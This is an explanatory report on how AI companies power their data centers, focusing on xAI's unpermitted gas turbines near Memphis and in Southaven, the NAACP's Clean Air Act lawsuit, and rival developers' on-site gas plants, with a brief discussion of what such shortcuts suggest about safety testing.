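# What AI developers' data center shortcuts reveal about the race and about AI safety

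## Why electricity limits the AI race, and which rules apply

AI developers are the companies that train leading AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI), which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. They train and run their models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips, which they have built very quickly in the last few years. Some sites run on gas turbines that started operating without an air permit. Others have every permit they need but still expose neighbors to noise and dirty air, raise electricity customers' bills, or add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Economists call such harms externalities because they fall on people who had no part in the decision and aren't compensated.

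The same companies decide how carefully to test an AI model before they release it. Observers disagree about whether the shortcuts outsiders can see are evidence about the decisions they cannot see. Some think that race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to move faster and take less care because the others may get ahead, affect both kinds of decision. Others think turbine permits and safety tests are too different for a company's handling of one to indicate how it handles the other. The argument starts with electricity because that is where the visible shortcuts are.

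### How much power an AI data center uses

Engineers rate a data center by the most electricity it can draw at one moment, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) puts a typical older data center at 1 or 2 megawatts or less, while new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach a gigawatt. xAI's turbine site near Memphis had a capacity of 1,775 megawatts in July 2026, enough for more than 1.4 million homes according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At that rate, a megawatt serves about 800 homes and a gigawatt about 800,000.

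Chips account for most of the load. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most AI models, draws several hundred watts when working hard. At 700 watts each, 100,000 GPUs need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that drew a full gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours. The world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Fewer than 50 such sites would use as much. The agency expects data centers to use 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

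A developer can install servers within months, but a grid connection of this size can take years. The utility first has to study whether its lines and transformers can carry the new load without causing failures elsewhere. Then it may have to build a substation, run high-voltage lines across other people's land, and wait for made-to-order equipment. If the region has no generating capacity to spare, someone also has to build a power plant. American utilities were also out of practice at expanding the grid. According to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, US electricity demand grew by only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, then by about 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025.

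How much data centers strain the electricity supply depends heavily on location. Chen and colleagues estimate that by 2030 data centers could use nearly half of the electricity generated in Ireland, but less than a tenth in Texas. These regional estimates are rough, because the researchers inferred where companies will build partly by using language models to analyze corporate reports and news coverage.

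### Four ways to get the power

Data centers get their power from the grid by default. This spares their neighbors most of the exhaust but still causes pollution elsewhere, because when US demand rises, the power plants that run harder are mostly gas and sometimes coal.

Where the grid can't supply enough power, a utility can build a new plant. The efficient choice for gas is a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine much like a jet engine, then uses the hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second turbine. Planning, permitting and building one takes years.

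A developer in a hurry can generate electricity at the data center, which is called on-site power, behind-the-meter power or "bring your own power". The fastest way is to install a row of gas turbines on trailers. xAI installed 27 near Memphis between August and December 2025, according to the complaint of the NAACP (2026), the civil rights organization suing the company. According to the law firm note *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, from Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs put each at more than 200,000 pounds and 100 feet long, about the length of two semi-trailers end to end. These are simple-cycle turbines, which waste their exhaust heat. A combined-cycle plant can be about 1.5 times as efficient, so the turbines on trailers may burn about 50% more gas for the same electricity and release about 50% more carbon dioxide.

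A developer that builds a permanent on-site plant skips the wait for the grid and can choose efficient turbines with full pollution controls, but it has to do substantial construction work and, for a large plant, get an air permit first. It can run trailer-mounted generators while it builds the plant. In July 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program, which restricts sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, does not apply to "islanded" plants, which stay entirely off the public grid (EPA, 2026).

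Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, are the pollutant at the center of most of these fights. Nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine in a hot flame, so every gas turbine makes some. The gases irritate the lungs, worsen asthma and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Combustion controls reduce NOx at the flame, for example by mixing the fuel with more air beforehand so that it burns cooler. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) cleans up the exhaust afterwards. The operator sprays in ammonia and passes the mixture over a catalyst, where the ammonia and the NOx turn into nitrogen and water vapor:

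4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

SCR commonly removes 80 to 90 percent of the NOx that reaches it, sometimes more. It needs an ammonia supply, a bulky housing for the catalyst, and exhaust within a certain temperature range. A combined-cycle plant already cools its exhaust by using the heat to make steam. Simple-cycle exhaust is usually too hot for ordinary catalysts, so the operator has to dilute it with cool air or buy a catalyst that can withstand the heat.

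Federal limits depend on these differences. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) sets the following ceilings for new turbines that burn natural gas, in parts per million (ppm) of NOx in the exhaust. A "large" turbine burns more than 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 90 megawatts of electricity.

| New gas turbine | Controls behind the limit | NOx limit |
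|---|---|---|
| Large, above 45% of full use over a year | Combustion controls and SCR | 5 ppm |
| Large, used less | Combustion controls | 9 or 25 ppm, depending on efficiency |
| Medium, above 45% of full use | Combustion controls | 15 ppm |
| Medium used less, or small | Combustion controls | 25 ppm |
| Temporary (small or medium, up to 24 months) | Combustion controls | 25 ppm |

These limits apply turbine by turbine, which has an odd result. Two large turbines that make 500 megawatts between them for most of the year must meet 5 ppm. The same output from 27 trailer units of about 18 megawatts each has to meet 15 ppm, or 25 if the units count as temporary, however many of them stand side by side. At 25 ppm a trailer may emit five times as much NOx per unit of fuel as the large turbine. Add the extra fuel it burns compared with a combined-cycle plant, and the gap comes to seven or eight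 times per unit of electricity. (Those are legal ceilings. Actual emissions can be lower.)

EPA considered a stricter limit for temporary turbines but decided against it, partly to keep them portable. The agency wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that turbines that can meet 15 ppm are generally bigger and more complex for the power they produce, which makes them harder to move.

### Air permits and the "temporary" turbine

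The major-source permit is the rule that covers a whole site. The US Clean Air Act requires this permit before anyone builds a large new source of air pollution. A plant is "major" if it could emit more than a threshold amount in a year, and regulators assume that it runs at full capacity unless an enforceable limit prevents that. For a simple-cycle gas plant in an area that meets the air standards, the threshold is generally 250 tons of NOx; in smoggy areas it is much lower. The applicant has to model the plant's effect on local air and install the best available controls, which for gas turbines can mean SCR. Once the application is complete, the Act gives the agency up to a year to decide.

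Construction can't start until the permit is issued. In May 2026, EPA proposed letting work that emits nothing, such as some site preparation, start earlier, according to the law firm Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026).

The federal government sets minimum standards for air pollution, and the states mostly carry them out. Each state writes a plan at least as strict as the federal template, and the plan becomes enforceable under federal law once EPA approves it, according to a court brief by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP. State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centers, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. Private parties can also sue to enforce the rules, in what is called a citizen suit. In its suit against xAI, the NAACP is seeking penalties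 of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, as reported by Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

Companies have reason to stay out of the major category because it could delay them by a year. One way to stay out is to accept a cap on emissions, which EPA's rules allow. VoltaGrid, a power company, holds a permit that limits it to 49.97 tons of NOx a year in an area where the threshold is 50, according to Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*. Environmental groups have still threatened to sue, alleging that companies divide or limit projects on paper to escape tougher controls and public review.

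A developer can also argue that its turbines are not a stationary source. Under the Clean Air Act, the manufacturer of a movable "nonroad" engine certifies that the model meets a standard, and the user needs no site permit for its emissions. EPA's rules can extend this treatment to piston engines that spend up to 12 months in one place. A turbine on a trailer that leaves within a year looks similar, and Mississippi's regulator took that view when it told xAI in July 2025 that the company needed no permits.

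EPA, however, has historically regulated turbines as stationary sources, even portable ones. Its definition of a nonroad engine excludes any engine already covered by a new-source standard, as turbines are. EPA has also never set nonroad limits for turbines, so an exemption could leave them "subject to no emission standards at all", as the agency put it in the Federal Register.

The January 2026 rule created a category of "temporary" turbines for units that stay up to 24 months. These units get the 25 ppm limit and lighter paperwork. They can still need a major-source permit, although the applicant may leave temporary emissions out of part of the air-quality analysis. If an operator keeps a unit longer than 24 months, it loses temporary status for the entire period. Swapping in another trailer or moving the unit across the site does not restart the 24 months.

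Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit on October 30, 2026, ruling that xAI's turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's assurance did not bind the court. She has not found the company liable. EPA could still change the rule. In January it left room for an exemption that would start if it adopts nonroad standards for portable turbines. Harder quoted John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, as saying in September that senior EPA staff had told the group of a hurried proposal. EPA's only response was to refer to the January rule.

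### Three grades of corner-cutting

Corner-cutting means saving time or money by skipping a precaution and leaving others with the cost or the risk. It can be unlawful, legally contested, or lawful.

A shortcut can be unlawful, contested or lawful. A company that runs fourteen turbines on a permit for ten is clearly breaking the law. Suppose another company parks forty trailer-mounted turbines behind a warehouse without a permit. This is contested if the state agency has written that no permit is necessary, the neighbors' lawyers say the federal rule requires one, and no court has given a final judgment. A third company might get every permit on time for a simple-cycle plant beside a town. If its permit doesn't require SCR, which reduces NOx emissions, it can lawfully leave SCR out and open four months sooner, but the town's residents will breathe more NOx.

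The grade depends on the law, so a court ruling could make the forty trailers unlawful, or a new EPA rule could make them lawful, without any change in their exhaust. The grades also matter for carry-over, the extent to which a company's conduct in one area predicts its conduct in another. A company that breaks a clear rule has shown that it will break rules, while one that picks the dirty but legal option has shown only that it will pollute other people's air to keep its schedule when the law allows it. The second case may be the closer parallel to AI safety, where the law leaves most decisions to the company.

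### What outsiders can see

Power plants are hard to hide. Major-source permits come with public notice and comment, and lawsuits put documents on the court docket. Anyone with a small plane or a drone can count turbines, and a thermal camera shows which ones are running. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes thermal drone footage of xAI's turbines operating, credited to the news outlet Floodlight. The law also gives outsiders numerical limits to measure against, in tons and parts per million.

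This may not last. EPA has proposed dropping the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller sources and letting state and local regulators decide. The plan could make it harder for people to learn about proposed data centers and comment on them, according to PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026). A company that keeps its emissions just under the major-source threshold might then build with little notice in some states.

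Safety work leaves less public evidence, and the company writes most of it itself. Leading developers generally publish a safety framework that describes which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. With a new model, they usually publish a report, often called a "system card", that describes the tests and their results. Occasionally a government institute or a nonprofit evaluation group tests a model or reviews the company's reasoning, mostly with access the company has agreed to give. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish some of this information, but companies keep a lot of discretion over what the documents include.

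Companies seldom disclose in a system card how many days the testers had, whether they asked for more, which tests were dropped for lack of time, or who argued against the release. Outsiders can't detect a skipped test with a drone, as they can some shortcuts at data centers. When these facts do come out, it is usually through former employees, leaks, lawsuits, or an investigation after something has gone wrong.

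## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, at a group of data centers in the Memphis area that it calls Colossus. It has twice started up a new Colossus on gas turbines that had no air permit, first in Memphis and then just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The second time, the NAACP sued. It filed satellite photographs and the company's emails to its regulator with the court, so outsiders know more about these turbines than about any other developer's.

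### Colossus 1

Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has said that building a data center from scratch would have taken up to two years, so the company looked for an empty factory. It reportedly considered eight locations before choosing a former Electrolux plant in an industrial park in South Memphis, according to Scientific American. An xAI subsidiary began leasing the property on March 22, 2024. The company says construction took 122 days.

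The grid could not supply enough electricity that quickly. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), 16 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 105 megawatts were powering the site by August 2024, and xAI had not applied for an air permit for any of them. The NAACP believes the site had 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts by March 31, 2025. The nearest neighborhood, Boxtown, is historically Black and already had a lot of industry nearby.

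Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials maintained the turbines needed no permit, although EPA's longstanding policy was that they did. The officials relied on an exemption for portable equipment that stayed in one spot for no more than 364 days.

Three turbine counts circulated in the spring of 2025, each measuring something different. xAI's January permit application covered the 15 turbines it wanted to keep permanently. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which, with Earthjustice, now represents the NAACP, flew over the site and photographed 35 turbines. Its thermal camera showed 33 of them giving off heat. A resident who read only the application would have thought the plant had less than half as many turbines as it did.

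SELC then threatened to sue. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department approved the permit for 15 turbines. It limited NOx emissions to 87 tons a year and required selective catalytic reduction (SCR), the exhaust treatment that removes most NOx. An SELC attorney told Scientific American that the other turbines left around the time similar machines began to appear in Mississippi. The NAACP and another group appealed against the permit, but the county's air board voted six to one in December to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to the anonymous *Wiki/Primary documents*. No court decided whether xAI had needed permits for the turbines it ran in the first year.

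According to the NAACP, xAI vice president Brent Mayo said at a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1.

### Colossus 2 and the Southaven plant

The second data center, Colossus 2, is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis. Its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, so the gas burns in Mississippi and the electricity crosses into Tennessee. A subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the Southaven property in July 2025.

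On July 25, Mayo emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about the plan and gave xAI's view that it could install and run the turbines without permits. MDEQ agreed four days later in a two-paragraph letter. It considered the turbines "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within twelve months. Neither xAI nor MDEQ cited any rule for the second reason, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The first three turbines arrived on August 1, three days after the letter.

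xAI's consultants kept MDEQ informed by email as the plan grew. In mid-August they expected 16 turbines, and by September 10 they expected 18. On December 11 they announced nine more, for a total of 27.

The 27 turbines had some pollution controls. Fourteen were small, at 13 megawatts each, and came with SCR, although crews had not finished installing it on the latest arrivals by January 8, 2026. The 13 larger turbines had only water injection, which cools the flame so that less NOx forms. Going by the capacities in the complaint, these accounted for 313 of the plant's 495 megawatts, so nearly two-thirds of the capacity had no SCR.

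xAI is building a permanent plant on the same property. MZX Tech applied for the plant's permit on August 22, 2025, and got it on March 11, 2026. The permit allows 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1,200 megawatts to emit 423 tons of NOx a year. The NAACP estimates that the 27 temporary turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,700 tons a year. That is nearly ten times as much per megawatt.

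The 1,700-ton figure is based on every turbine running all the time, so actual emissions were probably a good deal lower. On October 31, 2025, a thermal camera showed at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site running. Still, the threshold for a major source is 250 tons, and the next-largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the most recent year for which the NAACP could find data.

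On January 15, 2026, EPA restated in its new turbine rule that it has historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Nearly two weeks later, a Floodlight reporter flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and found 15 of the 27 turbines running. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, looked at the images and called what they showed "a violation of the law". EPA declined to answer Floodlight's questions about the turbines and referred the outlet to local authorities on permits.

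MDEQ replied that EPA's rule leaves permitting to the states and that nothing in it changed the turbines' status under Mississippi regulations. MDEQ was mostly right about the states' role in permitting, but Mississippi's air plan is enforceable under federal law, so the state can't waive parts of it at will. A court would have to decide whether the plan exempted these turbines.

### Counting the turbines

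Published counts of the Southaven turbines range from 18 to 69, mainly because xAI kept adding more. The counts below come from court filings, MDEQ figures reported by Scientific American, and a Reuters story on emails between regulators and xAI's representatives. Stanciuc (2026) summarized the Reuters story in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

| Date | Turbines on site | Who counted |
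|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | NAACP, from aerial photographs |
| January 2026 | 27 | xAI |
| April 7, 2026 | 27 | NAACP, from a satellite photograph |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | NAACP, from a satellite photograph |
| May 2026 | 46 | MDEQ |
| By June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| June 2026 | 60 | MDEQ |
| July 14, 2026 (date of report) | 59 | Reuters, from emails |
| July 2026 | 69 | MDEQ |

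Most of the counts differ because they were made at different times. The NAACP's complaint lists 27 turbines because it relies on a photograph from a week before the filing. A new photograph on the day of the filing showed 33, but news stories repeated the 27 for months because the lawsuit uses it. The 57 comes from court filings that Mississippi Today reported on in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). It is close to MDEQ's 60 for June and the 59 in the Reuters story, so the three counts were probably made within a few weeks of each other, even though the Reuters story came out in mid-July.

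Coverage of the October ruling added to the confusion. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that CNBC reported 27 turbines in Southaven, while TechCrunch quoted SELC as saying there were "at least 35" at "the Colossus site". The 35 are almost certainly the turbines at Colossus 1.

Stanciuc's headline is a little unfair to xAI. The 27 turbines the company acknowledged in January matched that month's aerial photographs, so it wasn't hiding half its fleet at the time. It later more than doubled the fleet, and the public learned of the expansion from regulators' records and satellite images.

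By July the first turbines were approaching MDEQ's twelve-month limit. On July 30 a Mississippi commission, acting through MDEQ, signed an agreement with MZX Tech that let 13 turbines keep running until the end of 2026 because the permanent plant was behind schedule. The rest are to leave in stages as the permanent turbines start up, and the newest can stay until July 2027. The permanent plant should be ready early in 2027, according to court documents cited by DeSoto County News.

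If xAI follows that timetable, the site will have had an unpermitted power plant for almost two years, under an exemption that covered only turbines removed within a year. The NAACP warned in May that a company could rotate turbines through a site and get "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan".

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sent xAI a notice of intent to sue on February 13, 2026, and filed suit on April 14 in federal court in northern Mississippi. The broadest of their three claims is that Mississippi requires a construction permit for any new stationary source of air pollution, large or small, and that xAI never applied for one. They also claim that the plant is a major source, which needed a major-source permit and the best available controls before construction began. Their third claim is that the plant falls under stricter federal rules for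 formaldehyde, a carcinogen. Those rules apply from 10 tons a year, and the NAACP estimates that the plant could emit 19.

The plaintiffs want the court to declare that xAI broke the law, stop the turbines until they have permits, order better controls and impose penalties. A shutdown order is a far bigger threat to xAI than a fine. At the maximum of $124,426 a day, the penalty for a single violation lasting from August 1, 2025, to the end of October 2026 would be about $57 million. Anthropic, another AI developer, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $41 million a day, for computing capacity at the two Colossus sites, so that penalty would equal about a day and a half of rent from one customer. The court could impose much more if it counted each turbine separately, but it could also impose less.

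On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues. To get one, plaintiffs have to show that they will probably win, that they will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, that this harm outweighs any harm the injunction would do to the other side, and that an injunction serves the public. The court scheduled a hearing for August 24 and then postponed it, according to a news report on Webull. Earthjustice listed no decision on the request as of November 22, 2026.

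xAI's defense is that it asked the regulator and the regulator said yes. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, agrees that the turbines needed no permit in their first year. He told Scientific American: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they’re not illegal."

This argument has some merit, since companies are supposed to consult their regulators and it seems harsh to fine one for following written advice. But xAI had proposed the exemption itself, and the agency, in a state that badly wanted the investment, agreed quickly and gave hardly any legal reasoning. Mississippi's rules also don't support the "temporary" half of the argument. They list fifteen kinds of equipment that need no permit, and equipment that stays for less than a year isn't among them. They also offer a special permit for facilities that will be at a site only temporarily, as the NAACP points out, which would make little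 sense if such facilities were exempt.

### The ruling of October 30, 2026

In June xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs should lose even if everything they allege is true. Judge Debra Brown rejected the motion on October 30.

Brown had to decide whether the turbines were "mobile sources," which Mississippi's air plan exempts from permits but doesn't define. EPA's regulations define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. A turbine on a parked trailer doesn't drive anywhere or carry anything, so it could only qualify as a nonroad engine, and EPA's definition of that category excludes turbines. The NAACP had made a similar argument, and Brown agreed that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts.

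Stan reported that she also considered MDEQ's letter and found that the agency had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this position did not bind the court.

xAI's other arguments were about who may sue. It argued that the NAACP had no right to bring the case under the Clean Air Act. In a July brief quoted in MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), it accused the plaintiffs of suing on behalf of others, either their members or the government. Brown ruled that the Act does give the NAACP the right to sue, a point that Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, put at the top of the story.

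xAI's constitutional argument was broader and would have ended citizen suits of this kind everywhere. Article II gives the president the power to enforce federal law, and xAI argued that Congress can't hand part of that power to private groups. Brown answered that people who bring citizen suits act for themselves, in their own name, and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power". The Justice Department had made a related argument in its own attempt to end the case, which she rejected on October 19.

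The ruling doesn't establish that xAI broke the law. The NAACP still has to prove its allegations, including that xAI and MZX Tech operate the plant and that its potential emissions exceed the thresholds. If it succeeds, the court will have to set penalties and decide whether to issue an injunction. xAI's reliance on MDEQ could still reduce the penalties, because the Clean Air Act requires courts to consider a violator's good-faith efforts to comply. An appeals court could also disagree with Brown, and in October the government asked one to pause the case.

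Even so, xAI's position is much weaker than before. It has never claimed to have permits for these turbines, but has argued that it didn't need any, mainly because the turbines are mobile. The judge who will hear the rest of the case has now rejected that argument. The remaining facts look hard to dispute, since many come from xAI's own consultants.

Delay may help xAI more than the law does. If the temporary turbines are all gone by July 2027 and the court hasn't yet ruled on an injunction, there will be nothing left to shut down. The court could still impose penalties for past use of the turbines, so the case wouldn't disappear as the dispute over Colossus 1 did, but xAI would have had the turbines for as long as it needed them.

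### Noise

The people closest to the plant complain about noise at least as much as about pollution. The acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates reported in March 2026 that the low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the normal background in a quiet suburb, depending on the distance. As a rule of thumb, ten extra decibels sound about twice as loud, so this is a difference of 20 to 40 decibels. Forty decibels is roughly the difference between a quiet library and a vacuum cleaner.

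xAI built a $7 million sound wall, which Scientific American's reporter found did little to muffle the noise. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby with her husband and children, said that the turbines keep the children awake. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile away wears earplugs at night, according to the NAACP. Residents also said that the noise got worse after March, as reported in Mississippi Free Press' *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven, NAACP Argues*. That fits the counts, since xAI began adding to its 27 turbines after March 3.

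Logsdon and other residents filed a proposed class action in June 2026 over lost sleep and falling property values. Their suit is separate from the NAACP's case and doesn't depend on whether the turbines needed permits, because a fully permitted plant can still disturb its neighbors unreasonably. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

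### The water-recycling plant

Data centers also need water for cooling. In Memphis, xAI promised to build a plant to treat municipal wastewater so that Colossus would not have to draw on the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. It broke ground on August 18, 2025, and the plant was supposed to cost $80 million, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*.

Construction then stopped with the plant only partly built. Doug McGowen, who runs the city's utility, told the city council he had learned of the pause "at the same time as everyone else". He said xAI had restructured and brought in an entirely new engineering team, and that SpaceXAI's president had told him work could resume in the first quarter of 2027. Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer, a local advocacy group, estimated that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million. If both figures are right, the project has gone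 well over budget, which may partly explain the pause. The additional $100 million is still small compared with what the company earns from the site.

The city can't do much about it, because officials never got a binding agreement. The city attorney, Tannera George Gibson, acknowledged to the council that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership", Scientific American reported. Jeff Warren, a council member, said xAI could have built in a way that spared the water supply but hadn't "because they’re in a race against time".

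### Which shortcuts were unlawful, contested or lawful

As of early December 2026, no court has found that xAI broke the law in Memphis or Southaven, so none of its conduct there can be firmly classed as unlawful.

The temporary turbines at Colossus 1 are a contested shortcut and will probably remain one. The county accepted the exemption, but EPA's policy suggested that it didn't apply, and the turbines were removed before anyone tested the question in court. Brown's reasoning suggests that xAI would have had a hard time defending them, but she was interpreting Mississippi's plan, and these turbines were in Tennessee.

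The legality of the Southaven turbines is also disputed, though the case that they are unlawful is now much stronger. Whether xAI could lawfully leave selective catalytic reduction (SCR) off the larger ones depends on the same dispute, because if the plant needed a major-source permit, xAI also needed a ruling on the best available controls before it built anything.

The dates matter more here than the category, because they suggest xAI decided that the electricity was worth the legal risk. When it brought in the first 27 turbines, in 2025, it had a letter from the state and could plausibly say it believed the letter. It added the other 42 after EPA had restated its position and the NAACP had given notice that it would sue. About 36 of those arrived after the suit was filed, going by the satellite photograph of April 14 and MDEQ's July count. A company that was just confused about the rules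 would probably have slowed down then, or at least applied for a permit for the additional turbines.

Keeping 13 turbines past their first year is also contested. MDEQ agreed to it, but in doing so dropped one of the two conditions it had based the exemption on. If there is a federal requirement, a state agreement can't override it.

The noise dispute is different, since the class action will depend on how much disturbance neighbors have to put up with. The 15 permitted turbines at Colossus 1 are lawful, and so is the 41-turbine plant in Southaven unless the environmental groups challenging its permit succeed. Both have pollution controls and emissions limits, so they are also the parts of the project where xAI took the fewest shortcuts.

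xAI built the data centers, which make money, and put off the water plant, which mostly benefits other people. This shortcut was lawful because nobody had made xAI sign a contract to build the plant.

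## How other AI developers have powered and sited their data centers

Other AI developers are also building gas plants beside their data centers, often with equipment about as inefficient as xAI's. xAI stands out mainly because it started dozens of turbines without an air permit. Permit problems delayed at least two rival projects. But most of the rivals' plants haven't started up yet, so these companies have had few chances to run turbines without a permit.

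### Plans for on-site gas

Developers were planning 177 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centers as of October 2026, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). That is roughly a seventh of total US generating capacity.

Most of these plants are only proposals. The market research firm Cleanview keeps a separate list, which totaled about 115 gigawatts in October. Of that, 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Construction hadn't started on more than 80% of that capacity, or nearly 90% if the total is taken as the 177 gigawatts.

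Much of the gas capacity proposed for data centers may never be built. The research firm BloombergNEF tracks 165 gigawatts of gas plants proposed alongside US data centers, but that figure isn't a forecast of construction, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Enverus, an energy analytics firm, forecasts that data centers and other new industrial sites will need about 30 gigawatts of on-site gas between 2026 and 2030.

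xAI dominated the early part of this market. In June 2026 only about 2 gigawatts of on-site power were operating at US data centers, and xAI had three quarters of it, as Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, found in *Bypassing the Grid*. Other companies then caught up quickly. xAI's 1,775 megawatts near Memphis in July would be little more than a third of the 4.9 gigawatts that Cleanview counted in the fall.

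Long waits give developers a reason to accept inefficient equipment. A grid connection can take seven years in northern Virginia, the biggest data center market, and some buyers of the most efficient gas turbines must wait until the early 2030s for delivery. Only one of the 59 projects Thomas reviewed planned to use those turbines. The rest chose smaller turbines, piston engines, fuel cells or secondhand machines.

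If developers build every on-site gas plant now planned in the US, the plants could emit 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035, according to BloombergNEF figures cited by Newsroom America. Getting the same electricity from the grid would produce 152 million tons less. The gap depends on how the grid would have generated that electricity. About 40% of US electricity comes from nuclear and renewables, but gas and coal plants meet most new demand.

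### OpenAI and its partners

OpenAI gets much of its computing power from Stargate, a data center program it runs with the software company Oracle and others. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, followed roughly the same plan as xAI's first data center, which was to start on gas power and move to the grid later. Crusoe, the company developing the site, finished ten gas turbines with a combined capacity of 360 megawatts in January 2026 and plans to have about 1 gigawatt. Once the grid connection is large enough and has proved reliable, the turbines can serve as backup.

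Crusoe has had to look hard for equipment. In December 2025 it ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner and had never sold a power plant. Thomas reports that Crusoe's chief executive had said the company had already "bought all the turbines we can get".

A second Texas site, in Shackelford County, will run on 620 piston engines with a combined capacity of 2.58 gigawatts. The supplier is VoltaGrid, which also provided xAI's first mobile generators in Memphis in 2024 and holds the permit whose emissions limit is 0.03 tons below the major-source threshold. The data center was well under construction in the spring of 2026, but satellite images didn't yet show any power equipment.

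Local opposition changed the design of Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico. The developers had planned gas turbines and diesel generators, but in April 2026 Oracle and its partner BorderPlex said they would use up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells instead. A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so it makes about 92% less NOx than a turbine, by Thomas' figures. It also avoids the water use of a conventional power plant.

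Fuel cells that run on natural gas still emit carbon dioxide and need a pipeline. New Mexico blocked the pipeline that would have supplied Jupiter, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 target. The developers have also promised 500 megawatts of renewable power by 2028 and another 500 by 2032.

### Meta

The pipeline company Williams is building two 200-megawatt gas plants with no grid connection for Meta's new campus in New Albany, Ohio, and expected to have both in service by the third quarter of 2026. Williams is also building a 350-megawatt plant for Meta in Bowling Green, Ohio. In El Paso, Texas, 813 small gas generators will supply another Meta data center off the grid for its first five years.

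Meta has signed several nuclear deals to power its computing in Ohio, including one for 2.1 gigawatts from existing plants. One of the new plants it has backed might open around 2030. Thomas found that companies across the industry do the same, announcing nuclear or renewable power but building gas first.

Meta has also put servers in large tents at New Albany, because tents go up much faster than ordinary buildings. The gas plants next door are a better example of corner-cutting, because the risk from the tents falls mostly on Meta's own equipment.

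Meta's largest campus, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, relies on the local utility, Entergy, for power. State regulators voted in August 2025 to let Entergy build three combined-cycle gas plants, with a total capacity of about 2.26 gigawatts, to serve the campus. The risk to other people is mainly financial. Meta's original contract with Entergy lasts 15 years and the plants could last twice as long, so Entergy's other customers might have to pay for them if Meta leaves.

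### Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Specialist developers usually build the gas-powered data centers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon use. The technology companies then rent the site or buy computing from the developer.

Crusoe is planning a 933-megawatt gas plant at the Goodnight campus in Armstrong County, Texas. Permit documents that Cleanview obtained list 20 turbines, 13 of them built around old Boeing 747 engines. Google has confirmed it is a partner in the campus, but as of June 2026 it hadn't publicly committed to buying the plant's electricity.

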